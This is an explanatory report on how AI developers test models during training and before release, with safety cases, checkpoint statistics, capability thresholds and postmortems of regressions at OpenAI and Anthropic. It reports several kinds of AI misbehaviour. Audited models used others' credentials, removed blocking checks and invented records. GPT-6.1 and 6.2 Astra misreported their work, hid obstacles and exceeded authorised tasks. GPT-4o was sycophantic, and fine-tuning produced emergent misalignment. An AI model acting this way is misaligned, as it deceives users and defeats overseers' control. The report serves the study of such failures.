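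A regression gate tests whether a candidate is worse than the incumbent. A candidate could pass the gate and still lack an adequate safety case, which is an argument that the risk is acceptable in absolute terms. For a training run, the main claim might be that another two weeks of training will not cause serious harm outside the test environment. Three supporting claims follow OpenAI's division of its safeguards: the model seldom attempts anything harmful, the *sandbox* (an isolated computing environment) contains any attempts it makes, and monitors catch any that the sandbox fails to contain.

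Each claim needs different evidence. For the model's behaviour, OpenAI's guidelines include software and human reviews of the training data, alignment tests, and worst-case stress tests. They also recommend tracking how often the model recognises a test and setting a threshold for blocking the run, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports. For containment, OpenAI recommends using checkpoints from frontier runs to attack the sandbox and find its gaps. Monitors need high recall, meaning that they catch a large share of misaligned actions.

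Suppose a model attempts something harmful in one task in 1,000, the sandbox fails to contain 1% of attempts, and the monitor misses 5% of those that escape. Multiplying the rates gives one unnoticed escape in 2 million tasks. This holds only if the failures are independent, but a model that can defeat the sandbox may also be better than average at avoiding the monitor. The safety case therefore needs tests in which a capable model tries to beat both safeguards together.

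OpenAI plans to make *adversarial audits* a core source of evidence for its safety cases. In these audits, AI agents search for misbehaviour, much as Petri's auditor does. The audits have already found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Like other tests designed to provoke failures, they can't be used to estimate how often a failure will occur in ordinary work.

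According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines also require another member of the team to look for holes in the safety case and write a dissent, which the training team must answer. Each senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run.

Outside organisations have begun to check some of the claims. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026, thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can make them do so, whether they have tried it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. A negative answer to the second or third question would rest on finding no such behaviour, so the assessors could be only as confident as their search was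 thorough. Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of an earlier promise to give outsiders the same access as employees.

OpenAI's leaders have since suggested that developers should prove their safeguards adequate each time a model is about to cross a set level of capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, they would prefer to base these levels on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity is calculated from the loss, which is easier to predict with scaling laws than benchmark scores are, so a developer might be able to forecast before a run whether the model will cross a level. But OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect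 improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a set level.

Feakins and colleagues, who study safety-critical systems, object that safety cases for AI mostly rest on final tests finding nothing wrong with the model. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that the final tests are only one part of the argument. Without that history, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made. OpenAI's guidelines partly answer this objection by moving the argument into training, but they cover only the reinforcement-learning stage, and Feakins and colleagues also criticise splitting a safety case into separate stages.

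A more basic objection, which they attribute to Greenblatt, is that writing a case for safety harms people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues think a properly made safety case does collect evidence about risks throughout development. OpenAI's written dissents are also a partial safeguard, but their value depends on whether reviewers will stop an expensive run because of one.

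In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Thezvi considers OpenAI's list far better than current practice but doubts that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced systems. One of his worries is that it relies on listing risks, and a developer can only list the risks that someone has thought of. He would also count any attempt at misbehaviour as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

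## How are checkpoints tested while a model is training?

An approved training run can still go wrong at any time in the weeks after it starts. A batch of bad data or a learning rate that is too high can damage abilities the model already had, even while its loss on the training data keeps falling. Developers therefore test checkpoints during the run and decide each time whether to let it continue.

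### A cheap suite often and a fuller one at milestones

For frequent checkpoints, the developer needs a suite that software can grade within minutes, such as a few hundred short questions. At milestones, such as the end of a training stage, the developer adds slower tests, including agent tasks, safety scenarios and every important slice.

The developer compares each checkpoint's scores with those of the last accepted checkpoint, the most recent one to pass the fuller suite, to see whether the model has got worse at anything. During pretraining, scores should rise, so even a steady score can be a bad sign. To judge whether scores are rising fast enough, the developer needs a reference run, an earlier run of similar design that shows roughly what score to expect after the same number of tokens.

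The developer also decides in advance how to respond to each result. A simple plan might look like this:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| All scores are within their limits | Continue |
| One checkpoint falls below a limit on the cheap suite | Keep training, retest the checkpoint and run the fuller suite |
| The loss persists over several checkpoints | Return to the last accepted checkpoint and change the data or settings |
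| The model commits a critical failure, or gains a dangerous ability for which safeguards are not ready | Stop until a named person approves a restart |

Returning to an old checkpoint without changing anything would probably lead to the same loss again.

### How often to test

Frequent tests use up computation, but with rare tests the developer may have to throw away days of training. Suppose a round of tests costs as much as $c$ hours of training, the developer tests every $T$ hours, and problems that require a rollback arise at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour. On average a problem starts halfway between two tests, so the expected waste per hour of training is

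$$\frac{c}{T}+\frac{\lambda T}{2}\qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad T=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda}}$$

If the fuller suite takes up half an hour of training time and a problem arises once every 25 days (600 hours), the best interval between tests is about 24 hours. A suite that takes up a twenty-fifth as much training time should run about every five hours.

This assumes that the first test after a problem detects it. If the developer needs five checkpoints to be sure there is a problem, the average delay grows from half an interval to four and a half intervals, and the best interval for the suite that uses less compute falls to about 1.6 hours. The formula also counts only wasted computation. An agent that uses tools during reinforcement learning could do real damage before the next test, which is a reason to test it more often.

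### Telling a passing dip from a lasting loss

Scores go up and down between checkpoints even in a healthy run. A low score may come from random variation in the model's answers, so the developer can start by testing the same checkpoint again. If the score stays low, that checkpoint may just be slightly worse than its neighbours, and testing the next few will show whether the model recovers.

Wang gives an example of how much neighbouring checkpoints can add to a comparison of two training runs. Runs A and B started from the same checkpoint, and their later checkpoints attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. B scored higher than A throughout, but this isn't conclusive. Every checkpoint attempted the same 500 tasks, so the score curves don't show data noise.

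When Wang ignored the pairing, A scored higher than B in many of the bootstrap samples. With pairing and one answer per task, B's lead had a *z-score* (the lead divided by its standard error) of 1.7, or a two-sided p-value of about 0.09. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the z-score to 3.5 and lowered the p-value to about 0.0005.

The improvement is about what the theory predicts. In these runs, the standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise. If the prediction variance is 1, the data variance is 1/36, or about 0.03. Averaging five checkpoints reduces the total variance from 1.03 to $0.20+0.03=0.23$. The standard error therefore falls by a factor of about 2.1, which would raise a z-score of 1.7 to about 3.6.

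Averaging scores across checkpoints works well for detecting a persistent gap, but it is slow to reveal a sudden loss. If the latest checkpoint's score drops by 5 points, a five-checkpoint average falls by only 1 point. A developer can use single checkpoints to flag a possible loss and the average to confirm it.

The reference score, which comes from the last accepted checkpoint, needs averaging too. If that checkpoint and the latest one each attempt 500 tasks once, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.6 points, given the noise levels assumed for the invented example. Averaging the latest five checkpoints reduces this only to 1.3 points, because the reference score still comes from a single run. Running the reference checkpoint five times as well reduces it to 1.0.

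A reference score that is high by chance also makes every later checkpoint look worse, so two low scores in a row are weaker evidence of a regression than they seem. Under the same assumptions, if the model has not really changed but one checkpoint falls below a one-sided 5% limit by chance, the next has about a 30% chance of falling below it too. Repeated testing adds more false alarms, so the plan above starts with an investigation rather than a rollback.

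### Choosing questions to suit the checkpoint

An early checkpoint may fail nearly every hard question and a late one may pass nearly every easy one, so much of a fixed suite tells the developer little. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates how informative each question is for a test taker of a given ability. In the version that matters here, the probability of a correct answer is

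$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability and $b$ is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The *discrimination* $a$ is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability.

A question provides $a^2p(1-p)$ units of information about ability, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. With $a=2$, a question the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly provides 1 unit, while one with a 95% chance provides 0.19. It would take about 132 questions at 95% to match the precision of 25 questions at 50%.

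*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) adapts the test to each checkpoint. It first uses the results of 102 existing models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of the questions in six benchmarks. It then gives the checkpoint one question at a time, always choosing the remaining question that is most informative for the current estimate of the checkpoint's ability. A correct answer generally leads to a harder question, and a wrong answer to an easier one.

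They tried it on six models with 61 to 94 checkpoints each and compared it with the accuracy on randomly chosen questions. Rank error measures how badly a model's result on one benchmark predicts its rank on another benchmark of the same ability. Instability is the total up-and-down movement of the training curve, divided by its net change. Lower is better for both:

| Questions per benchmark | Rank error, random → adaptive | Instability, random → adaptive |
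|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 → 10.1 | 29.0 → 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 → 8.8 | 19.1 → 6.5 |
| 100 | 16.9 → 8.7 | 19.8 → 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 → 8.3 | 10.2 → 4.9 |

On average, ten adaptive questions were almost as good as 500 random ones. On MMLU, the adaptive method beat random selection on both measures using a fiftieth as many questions. Most of the gain in stability came from choosing questions to suit the checkpoint. When Hofmann and colleagues estimated ability from 500 random questions instead, the curve was slightly less stable than the curve for plain accuracy.

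The method can also stop once its estimate is precise enough. For one model on HellaSwag, it needed about 20 questions at the start of training and more than 80 midway through. The method also avoids faulty questions, because they tend to have low discrimination. The 100-question sets it selected from MMLU contained 0.01 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.75 in random sets.

Adaptive testing suits the low-compute suite better than the regression gate. Two checkpoints may receive different questions, so the developer loses the task-by-task pairing that makes small losses detectable. A single ability score, like any average, can also hide a loss in one slice. If a new model is stronger than all those used to estimate question difficulty, the method can't distinguish the difficulty of questions that none of those earlier models solved, so the developer has to keep updating the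 estimates. Hofmann and colleagues tested the method only on pretraining, although they expect it to be useful in later stages.

### Safety behaviour that later training undoes

Developers often teach a model to refuse harmful requests and then train it further on something else. *Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of earlier learning during later training, and it can affect safety behaviour as well as skills. A model that passed its safety suite may therefore fail it after a week of further training on code.

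In *Emergent misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained model on examples of insecure code, and it began giving misaligned answers to prompts unrelated to code, such as "I am bored". Tests of the model's code alone would not have detected this.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied how emergent misalignment grows during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Qwen and Phi-4 models on several narrow datasets, such as risky financial advice. Judge models then scored 50 or 100 answers to each of more than 1,700 questions across three sets.

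In most cases, misalignment rose as the loss on the narrow training data fell, even though developers usually treat falling loss as a sign of progress. In some runs the loss fell quickly and then levelled off, so a developer who tests only the finished model or tests at long intervals may miss most of the change.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for a learning rate schedule that would avoid the side effect. They searched for pairs of runs in which one had learned the financial data at least as well as the other but gave clearly safer answers. The differences they found shrank as they evaluated more answers, which suggests that the differences were mostly noise. The search covered only one model and one dataset, but if the result holds more widely, returning to an earlier checkpoint means losing some of what the model has learned, and changing the data is the better repair.

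Fine-tuning can cause misalignment even without deliberately harmful data. Zhang and colleagues took chemistry questions from the website Stack Overflow and trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers. Both sets caused broad misalignment, although the downvoted answers caused more. A 2023 paper had already found that fine-tuning on harmless answers could weaken alignment somewhat. Developers therefore have reason to run safety tests after any fine-tuning, even if the data look safe.

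Harmlessness scores ranged from 73 to 99 depending on the question, so a very small safety suite can miss the damage. The models' internal signals before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in the later scores. A developer might eventually use such predictions to choose safety questions for the small suite, but would still need the full set at milestones.

### Capability thresholds as gates

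A regression gate reacts when a score falls. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability that triggers new precautions, so it reacts when a score rises. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets such thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, at two levels:

| Level | Example in cybersecurity | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| High | The model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Adequate safeguards before release, and security controls during development |
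| Critical | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | Adequate safeguards during development too, with a halt until OpenAI has specified them |

OpenAI first runs automated tests with score levels fixed in advance. It can then order "deep dives", such as having human experts try to draw out the ability being tested. The tests use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because refusals would hide its abilities. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since someone may later find better prompts or tools.

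The framework requires these tests before deployment. It applies them to a checkpoint during development only if OpenAI's forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, says that risk assessment "may" take place during development. Neither rule sets a fixed interval between tests.

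A developer who wants a fixed interval can tie it to the compute used. Testing at every doubling of compute gives many tests early in the run but few later. In a run of 5.5 trillion tokens, the last two tests would come at 2.75 trillion tokens and at the end, so half the run would pass without a test.

The longer the interval between tests, the further below the threshold the developer needs to act. Suppose the threshold is a 50% pass rate on 200 cyber tasks, and earlier runs gained at most 6 points between tests. The standard error near 50% is 3.5 points, so a one-sided 95% margin is 5.8 points. Subtracting both the 6-point gain and the 5.8-point margin from 50% means the developer should start preparing safeguards when the measured score reaches about 38%. This 12-point gap will be too small if the model improves faster than earlier ones did.

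METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that several companies' policies include timelines for testing during training and before and after deployment, and conditions for halting development. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends setting thresholds in advance and being ready to pause if the promised safeguards are missing.

Companies can also withdraw such promises. Anthropic had committed to pausing training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic rolled back that commitment in February 2026.

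A threshold also needs a rule for uncertain results. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This places the burden of proof where the non-inferiority rule does, so weak evidence leads to more caution. For example, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after tests over the previous few days, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, after further tests, *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. Waiting for confirmation would have delayed the precautions by more than three weeks.

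### OpenAI's pauses and stage reviews in 2026

OpenAI described its response in a post on 18 August. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It had also halted some uses of its most capable models inside its research clusters, then decided workload by workload what could resume. Many Astra workloads were still paused on the date of the post, and safety and alignment work had priority for restarting. OpenAI says the changes brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

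The largest planned reinforcement-learning run remained on hold, and OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. But its post doesn't give a test score or other result that would allow the run to begin. Without a condition fixed in advance, outsiders can't tell whether the evidence met the standard or the company decided it had waited long enough.

A second pause followed in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The stated reasons for the two pauses were security incidents and Astra's cyber abilities, not a checkpoint failing a regression suite, so a plan for stopping a run has to cover events that no suite measures.

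In its post of 18 November, OpenAI described safety reviews that take place only when a model moves to the next stage. The emphasis is on containing the model during research, testing its alignment and monitoring it during internal use, and preventing misuse and misalignment at scale after release. These reviews can't replace checkpoint tests, because a model may train for weeks without leaving the research stage. OpenAI's proposal to require safety documentation before a run continues would add a check within that stage.

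These are the company's own accounts, and outsiders have confirmed little of them so far. METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes by late October.

The outside assessors that OpenAI engaged in November will be able to examine checkpoints themselves. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will carry out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Researchers from Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will analyse models during training. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish them.

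## Why have regressions passed the tests?

Developers rarely explain publicly how a bad update passed their tests. OpenAI did after withdrawing a GPT-4o update in April 2025, and Anthropic did after faults in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026. These are the companies' own accounts, and they include few test scores.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

The April update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each looked beneficial. In its early assessment, the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

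The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. But OpenAI's A/B tests also count thumbs-up ratings, so the test partly measured what the training had rewarded. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so a model that flatters them can score well in both training and the A/B test. A larger A/B test would have had the same bias and made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

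OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. But none of that work was part of the launch process, and nobody had told the expert testers to look for sycophancy. Some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style, and some said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the positive measurements over these impressions.

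At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a Bloomberg report of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

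OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an early trial for volunteers. It also promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this one because it expected users to notice little.

### Claude's servers in 2025

A model can get worse for users when nobody has retrained it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run Claude:

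| Fault | Dates | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | From 5 August; fix deployed 4 September | 0.8% of those to Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| A server setting sometimes made unsuitable tokens likely, such as Thai characters in an English answer | 25 August to 2 September | Some to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| A compiler fault could drop the most likely token | Late August to 12 September | Some to Haiku 3.5, and possibly to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

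In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a problem related to the compiler fault. In August they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed the deeper compiler fault it had been hiding. That fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and its behaviour could change when someone turned on debugging tools.

Anthropic's usual checks missed all three faults. These checks were benchmarks, safety tests, performance measurements, spot checks and a first release to small "canary" groups. One reason Anthropic gives is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final answer may still pass. Another is that the company relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

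Suppose a request on the wrong server is 50 percentage points less likely to succeed. If 0.8% of requests are affected, the average pass rate falls by 0.4 points. Detecting that drop with 80% power would take about 64,000 tasks at the noise level of the invented example. If 16% are affected, the pass rate falls by 8 points and about 160 tasks would be enough, provided that the test requests are routed the same way as users' requests during that hour.

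The 0.8% also understates how many people the fault reached. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the fault had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so the fault affected some users much more than others.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback until late in the month. Privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Complaints jumped on 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change began sending more requests to the wrong servers, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two.

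Afterwards it built evaluations that better separate working systems from broken ones, added a check for unexpected characters, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the production systems.

### Claude Code in 2026

The next faults were in the product built around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes.

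On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium because long periods of thinking could make the program appear frozen. Its tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic judged the loss worth accepting. Users said the product felt less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that internal tests caught none of the three problems, but the drop in intelligence from this change did show up in them.

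On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break. The software was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when the user returned. Because of a bug, it deleted reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude had less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Users saw Claude forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices of tools.

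The change had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and tests that run without a break never create that condition. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One ran only on internal servers, and the other hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

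The third change was an instruction in the system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. It passed several weeks of internal testing with no regressions and went out on 16 April with Claude Opus 4.7. During the investigation, Anthropic used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

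Anthropic does not say how many tasks that evaluation had, whether 3% means percentage points, or what the margin of error was. With many evaluations, one may show a drop by chance, although a drop in two models makes that less likely. It's also unclear whether the original tests left out the kind of work that got worse or were too small to detect the drop. Finding "no regressions" in weeks of testing sounds like the no-detected-harm rule, and a 500-task suite would miss a 3-point loss more often than not.

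The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. Stella Laurenzo, from outside Anthropic, tried to measure it. InfoQ reports that she analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first towards editing first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but it is consistent with the symptoms she described.

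### The release that OpenAI stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model was less prone to "model laziness", such as giving up when a task became hard. But internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

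An agent that gives up less easily may also be more willing to go past a limit that blocks its task. OpenAI has not said that the two changes were connected, but a gate that measured only task completion could have counted both as progress.

The behaviours that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra are public, but press reports don't say which tests the model failed, by how much, or whether OpenAI had set a limit beforehand. OpenAI's October 2026 safety card for two other models names some of its tests for similar behaviour, including "Obeying Restrictions" and "Avoiding Deceptive Interactions with Users". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests a minimum standard. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, describes a regression from earlier versions,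 which suggests a comparison with the incumbent.

Whether a new model counts as a regression can depend on which earlier model it is compared with. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier release, to violate security and safety restrictions. GPT-6.1 Astra could therefore have been worse than GPT-6 Astra and still better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier version, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. The new model also had regressions. Thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This is close to one of the reasons for holding back GPT-6.1, which Jain had criticised for how it reported its work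 to users. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". OpenAI evidently accepts some loss on this kind of behaviour, but it hasn't published a tolerance, so outsiders can't tell why it accepted one loss and not the other.

No one can check whether blocking GPT-6.1 Astra was right, since the public never used it. The decision also came during a run of security incidents and political scrutiny, when a release would have been unusually risky for the company. The decision is good evidence that test results can stop the release of a valuable product, but weaker evidence that the same results would have stopped it at a less risky time.

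### Where the tests went wrong

The failures have five causes, and several of the faults had more than one:

| Cause | Faults |
|---|---|
| No test covered the behaviour | GPT-4o's sycophancy; stray characters in Claude's answers |
| The tests had too little power | Requests sent to the wrong servers; possibly the length limit |
| The test setup was unlike the product | Requests sent to the wrong servers; the bug in resumed sessions; probably the compiler fault |
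| The metric rewarded the fault | GPT-4o's A/B test |
| People saw evidence of a problem and released anyway | GPT-4o; the lower reasoning effort |

Adding more tasks of the same kind helps only when the problem is too little statistical power. Ten thousand more coding tasks would not have revealed GPT-4o's flattery, and running them in fresh sessions would not have revealed the bug in resumed sessions.

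### Should an expert's impression block a release?

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. The argument for this is that people can notice problems nobody has written a test for. OpenAI concluded that its testers had sensed a problem its other measurements missed.

But GPT-4o is one case, and it is well known because the testers turned out to be right. OpenAI has not published how often its testers felt uneasy about an update that then caused no trouble. Suppose 10 of 100 updates are bad, and testers object to 70% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. Only 28% of their objections would be correct, and a developer that dropped every update they objected to would discard 18 good ones to stop 7 bad ones.

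Even at that rate, an objection raises the chance that an update is bad from 10% to 28%, which is reason enough to delay the release for a few days and investigate. The testers of GPT-4o could have shown examples of what felt off, and OpenAI could have turned these into a small test, for instance by asking the same questions with only the user's opinion changed. A short delay to a personality update would have done little harm compared with a bad release to hundreds of millions of people.

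So experts should be able to block a release temporarily, and a named person should answer their objection in writing before the release goes ahead. If a new test finds nothing, that person can release the model and record why. The developer can also have testers compare the candidate and the incumbent without knowing which is which, and record their verdicts. After a few dozen updates, the developer would know how much weight to give the testers' impressions.

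Good impressions should not override a candidate's failure on a measured test, though, because people who have worked on a model for months and want to release it will often find that it feels fine.

### What the remedies can catch

Anthropic now says it will run a broad suite of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, separately for each model. This addresses behaviour that the tests didn't cover, and there is some direct evidence that it helps, because a broader set of evaluations did reveal the loss from the length limit. But Anthropic ran that set after the complaints, when it already knew there was something to find. Running a broad suite before every change will also raise more false alarms.

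Removing prompt lines one at a time helps to find the cause of a loss, especially when several changes interact. According to Anthropic, the length limit caused a loss in combination with other prompt changes. If two new lines are harmless separately but together lower the score by 3 points, adding either one to the old prompt doesn't lower the score, which is how separately tested changes to GPT-4o could all look good. Removing either line from the new prompt restores the 3 points. The method fails if each line causes the whole loss by itself, because the other line remains when one is removed.

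It also takes many trials. Testing 40 lines on two models requires about 90,000, because each comparison needs 1,130 tasks to detect a 3-point loss, and correcting for 80 comparisons would require more. A developer can avoid most of these trials by removing lines in groups first, then splitting only the groups whose removal affects the results.

Anthropic also plans "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before it goes further, to give slow or unusual faults time to appear, such as a bug that only an idle session triggers. Past cases suggest that a short wait would often not be enough. The routing fault lasted 30 days before Anthropic deployed a fix, the lower effort setting 34 days and the session bug 15. More time also helps only if someone measures the right thing during it. The length limit, for example, had already had weeks of internal testing.

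Gradual rollout, in which a growing share of users receives a change, limits the number of people a fault can hurt. It didn't prevent the faults of 2025, when Anthropic was already using canary groups. A rollout can miss a fault that affects only a small share of sessions. Suppose 1% of sessions resume after a long break, and a bug raises the share of thumbs-down ratings in those sessions from 2% to 10%. Over all sessions, the share rises only from 2% to 2.08%. Detecting that rise with 80% power takes nearly 500,000 rated sessions in each group. If the developer looks at resumed sessions separately, about 130 in each group are enough.

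A rollout can also show which change caused a problem. In 2025 Anthropic had no clear way to connect complaints to its recent changes, and in 2026 three changes overlapped. If the developer assigns each change to users at random and independently of the others, it can compare complaints from users with and without that change. This would not have fixed GPT-4o's A/B test, where flattering answers got better ratings. To catch the flattery, the developer needs a separate measure, such as a judge that checks a sample of answers for it.

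Continuous tests on production systems can catch faults that don't appear in the test setup. They work best when designed to detect a specific symptom. If one answer in 1,000 contains stray Thai characters, a check of 3,000 answers has a 95% chance of finding at least one, while a benchmark score would fall by at most a tenth of a point. Anthropic has not published results from its production tests. In 2026 it could immediately confirm that its servers had not caused the new complaints. The work it did after 2025 may have made this possible, although Anthropic doesn't say so. The tests did not initially reproduce the faults in Claude Code itself.

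Anthropic's other answer to that difference is to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code. It also reran its automated code reviewer on the change that caused the session bug. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless changes the reviewer would also flag.

Users' reports helped expose the faults in all three incidents, and Anthropic credits users with making it possible to find and fix the ones in Claude Code. These reports will help less as agents work with less supervision. One commenter quoted by InfoQ points out that a person in a conversation notices a drop in quality and corrects it, while in an automated process nobody may notice until three tasks later. In automated processes, the developer can track the agent's behaviour directly, as Laurenzo did when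 she counted how often Claude did research before editing.
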